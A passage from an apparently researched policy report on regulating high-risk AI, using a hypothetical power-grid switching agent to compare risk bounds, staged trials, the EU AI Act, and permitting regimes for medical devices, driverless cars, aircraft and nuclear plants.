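At 200 commands a day, the agent issues 73,000 a year. The first bound implies at most about seven dangerous attempts a year, and the second implies that the interlock lets through at most one in 10,000 of them. The risk of a death is therefore at most about 1 in 1,400 a year, which would be unacceptable by the standard of British nuclear power. Running the interlock test for 35 days instead of three and a half could lower this limit to about 1 in 14,000.

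These figures are probably too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds from the rule of three makes the combined estimate even more conservative, so the true risk may be far lower. The regulator can't tell how much lower without more evidence.

The third claim matters more. If one crew in 1,000 starts work before registering, the interlock has no record that the crew is there. Seven dangerous attempts a year would then give a yearly risk of about 1 in 140. Further testing of the interlock would not reduce this risk, and a reviewer who looked only at the AI would miss it. The operator would do better to change its procedures, for example by keeping the equipment locked until the crew has registered.

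A safety case can also leave out hazards that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihoods. They suggest using risk model results as evidence in safety cases. Littlewood and Strigini found that people usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly.

Critics also object that safety cases can become mere paperwork. The company that wants approval writes the case, so its staff have an incentive to look for favourable evidence and stop when they have enough. The document may grow so long that the regulator checks only whether every section is there. After approval, it may sit unread while the system changes. Britain's bank supervisors similarly relied on HBOS's own assurance that it had met their conditions.

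The regulator can guard against this by trying to refute the argument. It might repeat the test behind the claim that would do the most harm if it were false. It should also ask the company which result would have made it withdraw the agent. If the company can't name one, the test probably couldn't have changed the company's decision.

### Widening use in stages

A regulator that starts with a small trial has to decide how fast to let it grow. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a month without failure, the chance of a second such month is 1 in 2, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. The chance is also 1 in 11 if the operator runs the agent on ten similar networks for one more month. Engineers normally know more than this about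 a system, but they need good grounds for any extra confidence.

Before the trial begins, the regulator should set a stopping rule for each stage, specifying what result would pause or end the trial. For the grid agent, the rule could count commands that the interlock blocks, since these reveal dangerous behaviour without hurting anyone. Suppose the regulator can accept one blocked command in 10,000. At that rate, a three-month trial of 18,000 commands should produce about two. If the rule pauses the trial at the fifth, it would pause an acceptable agent's trial about 4% of the time. It would almost certainly pause the trial of an agent ten times worse, after 25 days on average. But an agent only twice as bad would pass about 70% of the time, so a short trial catches serious faults much more reliably than moderate ones.

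A statistician can work out such a rule in an afternoon. The regulator also needs an engineer to decide which blocked commands were dangerous, and someone on duty who can read the live records and has authority to switch the agent off. Setting the rule in advance matters because, once the agent is running, the operator will have spent money on it and will find a plausible excuse for each blocked command.

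Updates are the hardest part to manage. Sending every new version back to the first stage would be safest, but an agent updated every three months would never leave that stage. As a compromise, the operator could replay the 18,000 recorded situations to the new version and compare its commands with the old ones. If none of the new commands is dangerous, that supports a bound of 1 in 6,000 on the rate of dangerous commands before the new version runs on the network. The replay can't show how the network would have responded to different commands, so the new version should still spend some time on the minor circuits first.

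## How does the EU AI Act control high-risk uses?

In the EU, the seller of a grid agent will have to present its evidence in the form the AI Act prescribes. The Act is the main general law that regulates AI by how it is used. It bans a few practices and classifies some other uses as high-risk. High-risk uses remain legal, but both the provider and the deployer will have duties, starting in December 2027 at the earliest.

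### Two ways into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk, each based on an annex. Annex I lists existing EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and that product's safety law requires an outside body to check the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

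The grid agent is control-room software and not a product under any of the Annex I laws, so its status depends on Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies what a safety component is. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent sold only to reduce losses on the lines should now count, because its failure could kill a repair crew.

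The seller has two arguments left against classifying the agent as high-risk. First, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) equate a system's intended use with the purpose its provider defines, and this provider never mentioned safety. Second, the original Act's recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. An agent that does the switching is arguably part of how the network functions. On that reading, the Act would cover a device that monitors the agent but not the agent itself, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted.

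The Commission published its draft guidelines in May, before the definition changed, and the final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

The draft does close two loopholes. The agent would still be high-risk if an engineer approved every command, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The seller also couldn't split the agent into one module that proposes commands and another that executes them, and claim that each is harmless. The Commission would assess linked components, including AI agents, as a single system.

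### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
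- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The law firm Freshfields cites sorting documents into predefined categories as an example of a narrow procedural task.

A narrow task can still be dangerous. Suppose a small AI tool copies repair crews' registrations from their phones into the list that the interlock reads. The tool makes no decisions, but if it drops an entry, the interlock has no record of that crew. The provider could plausibly call this a procedural task. An official who knew how the interlock worked would object, but only if they heard about the tool.

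Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Those that claim it must document their reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to any authority that asks for them. Since the July amendment, the database entry no longer has to summarise why the provider considers the system exempt. An authority with few staff will therefore find it harder to pick out doubtful cases from the database.

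### What the seller and the grid operator must do

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) set out the provider's main duties. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider must identify foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. The Act gives no figures for these thresholds, so one provider might accept one dangerous command in 10,000 and another might accept one in 1,000, as long as each can defend the remaining risk as acceptable.

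Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the agent to be relevant and sufficiently representative, so a test set drawn only from mild spring days would be hard to justify. Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the grid operator how accurate the agent is and when it is likely to fail. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the agent be able to understand and override its output and stop the agent. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust but does not require an interlock.

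Article 26 requires the grid operator to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the operator has reason to believe the agent is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private firms to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they deploy it. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so the grid operator would not need to complete one.

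The Act also covers a company that turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one, such as a grid operator that gives an AI office assistant control of circuit breakers. That company becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. Under the July amendment, the original provider must then share its documentation and the known ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these obligations if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will presumably add that condition to their terms of sale, which would leave the grid operator responsible for a system it can't examine properly.

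### Who checks the agent before it goes on sale?

The seller assesses its own agent under a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it designed the agent as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on European products and enters the agent in a national register. The Act does not require public authorities to evaluate and authorise the agent, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* points out, so no official has to read the documentation before the agent starts operating.

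Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside check, and a biometrics provider that fully applies official standards may choose internal control instead. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. The procedure for Annex I products depends on the product law. The July amendment confirms that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

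The amendment also created a list of codes for the types of AI system each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers AI agents, but an agent for the power grid will not need approval from a body with that code.

The Act's recitals justify this arrangement by citing professional certifiers' limited experience with AI outside product safety. That was fair in 2024, and compulsory outside checks might have led to long queues or carelessly issued certificates. But self-assessment gives the seller's engineers a role similar to that of Boeing's representatives, without a regulator to appoint them. The Commission can change this without a new law, because Article 43 lets it require a notified body for the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Electricity supply would be a good place to start.

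Once the agent is in use, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception could let providers make small updates quickly, but a careless provider could describe its future updates so broadly that it never has to repeat the assessment.

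### Does the list match the irreversible harms?

The previous discussion of irreversible failure compared six uses of AI. The table shows how the Act treats each of them.

| Use | Place in the Act | Who checks before sale or use |
|---|---|---|
| Switching circuits on a power grid | Annex III, if the agent is a safety component | The provider |
| Helping to design a pathogen | No listed use; separate duties for the most capable models | The model's provider |
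| Launching nuclear weapons | Excluded, as a military use | Nobody under the Act |
| Setting drug doses in hospitals | Annex I, if the software is a medical device | Usually a notified body |
| Building the next AI models | No listed use; a research exemption may apply | Nobody, in most cases |
| Deciding welfare claims | Annex III | The provider |

The case for special controls is strongest for AI used in pathogen design and nuclear launch, but the Act's high-risk class includes neither use. AI used for welfare decisions gets the same kind of check as AI used in the power grid, even though welfare decisions are much easier to correct.

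Seven of the eight areas in Annex III mainly protect people's rights. The other, critical infrastructure, takes up about ten of the 147 pages in the Commission's draft guidelines on the annex. The list is still defensible, because some violations of rights are also irreversible. If an AI system helps to reject a genuine asylum claim, the applicant may be sent home and killed. But the Act doesn't treat that use more strictly than software that grades exams, which suggests that the list wasn't based on whether people could recover from a failure.

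Before adding a use to Annex III, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how easily its outcomes can be reversed. Under Article 7, however, outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. This factor therefore can't distinguish a wrongly marked exam from the death of a repair crew. The Commission can also add uses only within the eight existing areas, so listing pathogen design would probably need new legislation.

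The Act applies a stricter test to trials. A provider may try a high-risk system in real conditions outside a supervised scheme only if people can effectively reverse and disregard its decisions. That would allow the grid agent to open a minor circuit, but not to close one where a crew might be working. This condition no longer applies once the agent is on sale. The July amendment's new rules for trials of cars, aircraft and machinery also omit it, presumably because the harm from a collision can't be reversed.

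The Act excludes military uses because defence and national security remain the responsibility of the member states. The exclusion covers systems used exclusively for those purposes, so an agent that manages a power grid isn't exempt just because the grid also supplies an army base.

### Why the duties start late

The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main dates.

| What starts | Original date | New date |
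|---|---|---|
| National schemes for supervised trials | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Keeping the original start date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified.

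A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, the seller of a grid agent has to guess what "sufficiently representative" data means, and any of 27 authorities may disagree with its guess. Companies would have spent money on documents they might have had to rewrite a year later.

The case against the delay is that companies can deploy the systems without the controls while officials prepare. The delay also leaves the public less protected because governments were slow to prepare, and the new dates do not depend on anyone being ready. The amendment only asks the Commission to ensure that standards and guidance are in place in time. If they are late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to postpone the controls again.

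In 2025, when a postponement was still only a proposal, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* warned member states not to delay their own preparations because of it.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the dates. If the seller lawfully puts one copy of its agent into service before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A grid operator that installed an agent in autumn 2026 might therefore never have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private grid operators have no such deadline.

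This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes. A seller that discovers a weakness might leave it in place because a thorough fix would end the exemption. Most AI products change too often to keep the exemption for long, but an official will have to decide when a retrained model counts as a new design, which is difficult without access to both versions.

The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes.

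### The authorities that will enforce the duties

Member states have given this work to very different bodies. Spain created a single AI supervisory agency, AESIA, and Hungary planned a dedicated AI office. Finland chose its transport and communications agency to run supervised trials, and the Czech Republic chose its standards agency to set up its own. These bodies start with different strengths, such as a communications regulator's skill in inspecting companies or a standards body's skill in writing tests.

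The Act sets no minimum number of expert staff for these authorities. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but the final version of the July amendment leaves critical infrastructure with national authorities. If OpenAI sold its own grid agent in Portugal, the AI Office would supervise the model and a Portuguese authority would supervise the agent. So every member state, including those too small to have many such experts, needs access to someone who understands both AI agents and power networks.

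The supervised trials, called regulatory sandboxes, are one way for authorities to learn. A company and an authority agree on a plan, and the company then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time. Financial regulators have used them since 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* reviewed each country's public plans in June 2025, 14 months before the original deadline. Only Spain had a sandbox running, and 16 of the 27 member states had published no detailed plans.

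Spain received 44 applications and accepted 12. One accepted system protects data flows in electricity distribution from cyberattacks, and another gives early warning of incidents in crowds. The rest included tools for credit scoring, facial recognition and recruitment. An authority that wanted to advise all 12 properly would need to know about banking, policing, employment law and power networks, as well as AI.

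Experience with financial sandboxes suggests that this is expensive. Those sandboxes need close supervision and help only a few companies at a time. There is also little research on whether they work. A company may lose trust in a sandbox if its staff can't follow the technical details. Member states may run joint sandboxes, which would suit small countries, but none had announced one by June 2025.

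Companies may not want to take part. They receive a report on what they tested, which later assessors must take into account, but no certificate. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the AI Act but remains liable for any harm it causes. It also shows its weaknesses to officials who could stop the trial. A large company with good lawyers may prefer to apply the standards on its own once they exist. Authorities would then learn mostly from small firms, and perhaps from firms that choose the country that seems most lenient.

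A company that wants to run a trial outside a sandbox must send its plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved under the Act, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An authority with no one who can understand a test plan for a grid agent could therefore approve the plan by failing to respond.

### South Korea's version

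South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, takes a similar approach. It classes AI systems as "high-impact" if they could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, healthcare, transport, hiring, lending and public services. Providers must manage risks, keep documents and arrange human oversight. The law excludes defence and national security uses.

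The Korean list of high-impact systems includes energy supply without requiring the system to be a safety component, so the seller of a grid agent would have less room to argue from its marketing materials that the system isn't covered. A company can also ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact. That would settle the grid agent's status before anyone installed it, although the ministry would need staff with enough expertise to classify it correctly.

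South Korea's penalties are far weaker than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU AI Act, the fine for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A big technology company could treat the Korean fine as a minor business expense, so compliance will depend heavily on whether companies want to stay on good terms with the ministry.

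## What do permits for medical devices, self-driving cars, aircraft and power systems show?

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet, so they have no record to judge. Regulators of medical devices, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have long decided whether companies may put dangerous machines into use, and some of those machines now contain AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that contain AI, while Europe's aviation regulator is still writing its rules for AI.

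### How a medical device reaches American patients

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that all device makers must register, report adverse events and meet manufacturing quality rules. Any further requirements before sale depend mainly on the device's class.

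| Route | Devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
| De novo classification | New kinds of device | The risk is low or moderate, although no comparable device exists |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

To get a 510(k) clearance for software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans, a company compares the software's technology and test results with those of an older device that has the same purpose. It doesn't have to try the software on patients first. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so a long line of products can rest on little clinical evidence. By July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list (96%) had come through this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest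 Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

Some medical software needs no permit. Congress excluded programs for hospital administration and healthy living. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors, as long as the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice, though a busy doctor may not do so.

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. About three-quarters of the devices are in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Radiology software suits this kind of permit because it can be checked in two ways that AI that talks to patients cannot: a company can test it on stored scans whose outcomes doctors already know,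 and a radiologist can compare its answer with the image.

### Approving changes in advance

A medical permit covers a device as it was on the day of the review. If the company later changes the device significantly, it generally has to make a new submission. That works for a hip implant, but an AI developer may want to retrain its model several times a year.

In 2022 Congress let companies include a "predetermined change control plan" in their applications. The plan describes the changes a company intends to make and how it will assess each one. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. For the stroke software, a plan might allow retraining on scans from a new brand of scanner if the new version still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company would need a new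 submission to use the software on children.

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption, but the seller of a grid agent would assess its own plan. In the US, an FDA reviewer reads the plan before the device goes on sale and can object that the test set is too easy. An energy regulator could copy the FDA's approach. It would need someone who can tell a strict plan from a vague one, but reviewing one plan per product is far less work than reviewing every update.

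### What the recalls reveal

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices by whether the company had reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data or a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one fault could count as several events.

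Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate study of 903 devices, also linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers Lee and colleagues reported.

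Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the number of AI devices has grown quickly and many had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, imply that recalls are still most common in the first year but less concentrated there. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that.

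Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more copies of each device, and faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices.

The 6% recall rate reflects only faults that somebody noticed. If the stroke software and the radiologist both miss a small stroke, nobody reports an error. The study also excludes software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data, which would make someone look for unreported faults.

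### A chatbot in the dose-calculator category

In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device with generative AI, which produces text or images. Two weeks later, UpDoc announced that it had such a device, which patients could talk to. The FDA had cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). In September, The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) still put the number of authorised generative AI devices at zero.

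The FDA compiles its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. On the list's web page, the agency encourages companies to provide information that would help it identify products containing language models. Until they do, an outsider who learned of a dangerous fault in one company's language model could not use the list to find every device built on it.

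UpDoc's app helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan that their own doctor sets. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as other dose calculators. Reviewers could therefore judge the most dangerous step with methods they already had, as with the interlock on the grid. However, if the model records a blood sugar reading of 108 as 180, the dose will be wrong even if the algorithm works as designed.

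On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper proposes ranking risk by how strongly the software directs its user or acts on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA also suggests testing these devices on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, somewhat as medical schools assess doctors.

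After launch, a company might repeat the benchmarks or have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. The FDA asks whether companies that do more of this monitoring could do less study before launch, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. That would be reasonable for an app that drafts exercise plans, but unwise if the app's mistakes can kill someone before the next check.

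The paper poses 26 questions (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) and is not even draft guidance. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*).

### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a series of permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. It must first test with a safety driver, then without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Only then can it apply for commercial use. A robotaxi company must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission as well, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

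The DMV adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require up to 500,000 miles of testing as well as a safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. At the rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, an average driver would have about a 68% chance of covering 500,000 miles without a reported injury. The requirement is more useful for giving the company time to find common faults, and the DMV some experience of the company, before the safety driver leaves the car.

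### The Cruise case

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that held DMV permits for driverless testing and commercial use. The driverless car braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a collision from the side, so the car then pulled over, as its designers intended after such a collision. The woman was trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured.

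Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had never mentioned the dragging aloud.

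The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial use, with immediate effect, but let the company keep testing with safety drivers. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

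The suspension came 22 days after the crash. The DMV lacked the full video for half of that time, so missing information delayed the suspension as much as deliberation did. An official did not need to know any machine learning to request the recording from before the impact until a tow truck arrived. Once the DMV had the facts, the staged permits let it withdraw the dangerous permission without shutting down the company's whole test programme.

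The crash also shows why a safety case should cover automatic responses that become dangerous when the system misidentifies an event. Pulling over is normally the safest thing a damaged car can do, but only if its software has correctly identified what just happened. Similarly, a grid agent that automatically restores power after a fault could endanger a repair crew if the crew caused the fault by touching a line.

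### What California changed, and the record since

California's 2026 rules expand crash reporting and require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An official who is worried but not certain can therefore limit a company's operations without suspending them. If a company's cars brake badly in heavy rain, for example, the DMV can keep them off the road when it rains.

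ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and that police can cite a driverless car for a traffic violation. When an emergency official closes off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it for as long as the official specifies, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Officials can check compliance with these duties by phoning the company and timing its response.

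The best evidence on safety is still Waymo's record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But Waymo and Cruise held the same kinds of permit from the DMV, so Waymo's good record is stronger evidence about the company than about the permits. The DMV needs its reports to distinguish future companies like Waymo from those like Cruise.

### Aircraft components that learn

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into levels by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) described the levels to a conference of aviation authorities in September. The last column of the table applies these levels to the grid agent.

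| Level | Relation between the AI and people | Grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no link to decisions | Sorts sensor readings |
| 1 | Helps people to analyse information or decide | Recommends a switching command |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Switches minor circuits while an engineer watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Runs the night shift alone |

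Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing its behaviour back to written requirements. If a manufacturer trains a camera system to recognise runways, engineers can trace the system's behaviour only part of the way, because it depends on the photographs in the training data and nobody has written down what a runway looks like in terms the system uses.

EASA's answer, called learning assurance, extends the checks to the data and training. The manufacturer has to state what the system is for and the conditions it will work in, such as daylight landings at paved airports. It then shows how it selected and labelled the training photographs and why they represent those conditions. It tests whether the trained model recognises runways that were not in its training data, and whether glare or a dirty lens causes errors. The results become part of the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment,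 and the operator monitors the system in service for signs that conditions no longer match the training data.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match how far people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether that person could realistically perform their role when something goes wrong.

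Very little of this is binding yet. EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed guidance that also covers Level 3, with comments due by 12 August, according to its announcement. It had separately proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 to carry the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a further proposal to apply these specifications to each part of aviation would follow in 2026. EASA's September account listed only the November proposal.

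Learning assurance therefore has no record of accidents or recalls by which to judge it. Its main advantage is that EASA's staff already know how to certify flight software and what a safety assessment should contain. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that an experienced regulator can miss a fatal flaw even in conventional software if it doesn't examine the right part. EASA's questions for authorities include what expertise, documents and access they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors.

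### What nuclear regulators would accept

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States (the CNSC, ONR and NRC) concluded in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They also concluded that testing alone cannot give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe. This was the first time that regulators from different countries had jointly written principles for AI in the nuclear sector, according to ONR's *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024).

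The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions.

| | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | People have little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure hardly affects safety | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region three, such as help with maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as control and protection of the reactor |

In region four, either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must limit the damage when it fails. Since nobody can yet prove that the AI will work, the regulators favour sturdier equipment. They suggest pairing the AI with the simplest possible technology and using conventional systems to restrict its outputs to a range where every output is safe. They also say that in some uses the consequences of failure may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI. On the grid,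 switching in a quiet suburb would fall in region two, while energising a line under repair would fall in region four unless an interlock blocks the command.

An AI system can also move from one region to another without anyone intending it. The paper's example is an AI that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbines and recommends skipping some jobs. The turbines are not safety equipment, but less maintenance could cause more sudden turbine shutdowns, each of which forces the reactor to shut down and puts demand on its protection systems. To notice this, a reviewer needs to know how a nuclear plant works and hardly anything about AI.

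The FDA's proposal for generative AI uses almost the same two axes as the nuclear paper. Regulators in very different fields arrived at similar schemes, which suggests that the sorting is sound. But sorting is easier than quantifying the risk, and the nuclear regulators say explicitly that their chart does not cover how to do that.

### AI in control rooms

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by America's CISA and its Australian counterpart, published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

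The agencies describe an industrial network as a series of levels, from sensors at the bottom to the company's office computers at the top. Simple predictive models, such as one that warns of a failing generator, typically run on the lower levels, and language models at the top, sometimes on data copied from below. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. Under that arrangement, an agent could recommend switching commands but could not carry them out, because that would require sending commands into the network.

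For AI that does control equipment, the agencies advise keeping a person in the loop and warn that problems may escalate before operators notice them. They say the system should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and its logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. They also advise buyers to keep the right to switch off AI features in their equipment, and to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can act inappropriately.

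This is sensible advice, and an energy regulator could turn most of it into licence conditions with little extra work. But for now a grid operator can ignore it, because the document describes every action under it as voluntary. The joint nuclear paper is not a requirement or official guidance either.

Nuclear operators, by contrast, must by law show their regulator that they adequately control the risks of their plants, whatever technology they use. An operator that can't explain how its AI might fail will therefore struggle to get permission. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. That review may soon be partly out of date, because the agency proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing in July 2026 for reasons other than AI, according to Power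 Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

Electricity networks have binding rules too, such as America's mandatory reliability standards, but these mostly concern cybersecurity, equipment and staff. In the EU, the AI Act will impose the first binding duties specific to AI agents that work as safety components.

### Which controls rest on existing expertise?

| Sector | Expertise behind the control | How officials can stop a use |
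|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Clinical and engineering review, with most experience in radiology | Order a recall, though companies start most recalls themselves |
| Self-driving cars | Licensing, crash reports and traffic enforcement | Suspend a permit or restrict the fleet |
| Aircraft | Certification of flight software | Ground the aircraft |
| Nuclear plants | Layers of independent protection | Refuse permission or order a shutdown |
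| Electricity grids | Protection equipment and network planning | Depends on the operator's licence and national law |

California's control requires the least knowledge of AI. Officials first grant a limited permit, then read reports from the road and withdraw it if the reports are bad. A small regulator could do this, but it relies on honest reports and on accidents small enough to learn from. Nuclear regulators can't wait for accidents, so they concentrate on the equipment around the AI. They depend less on the AI developer's honesty and much more on having engineers who understand the plant.

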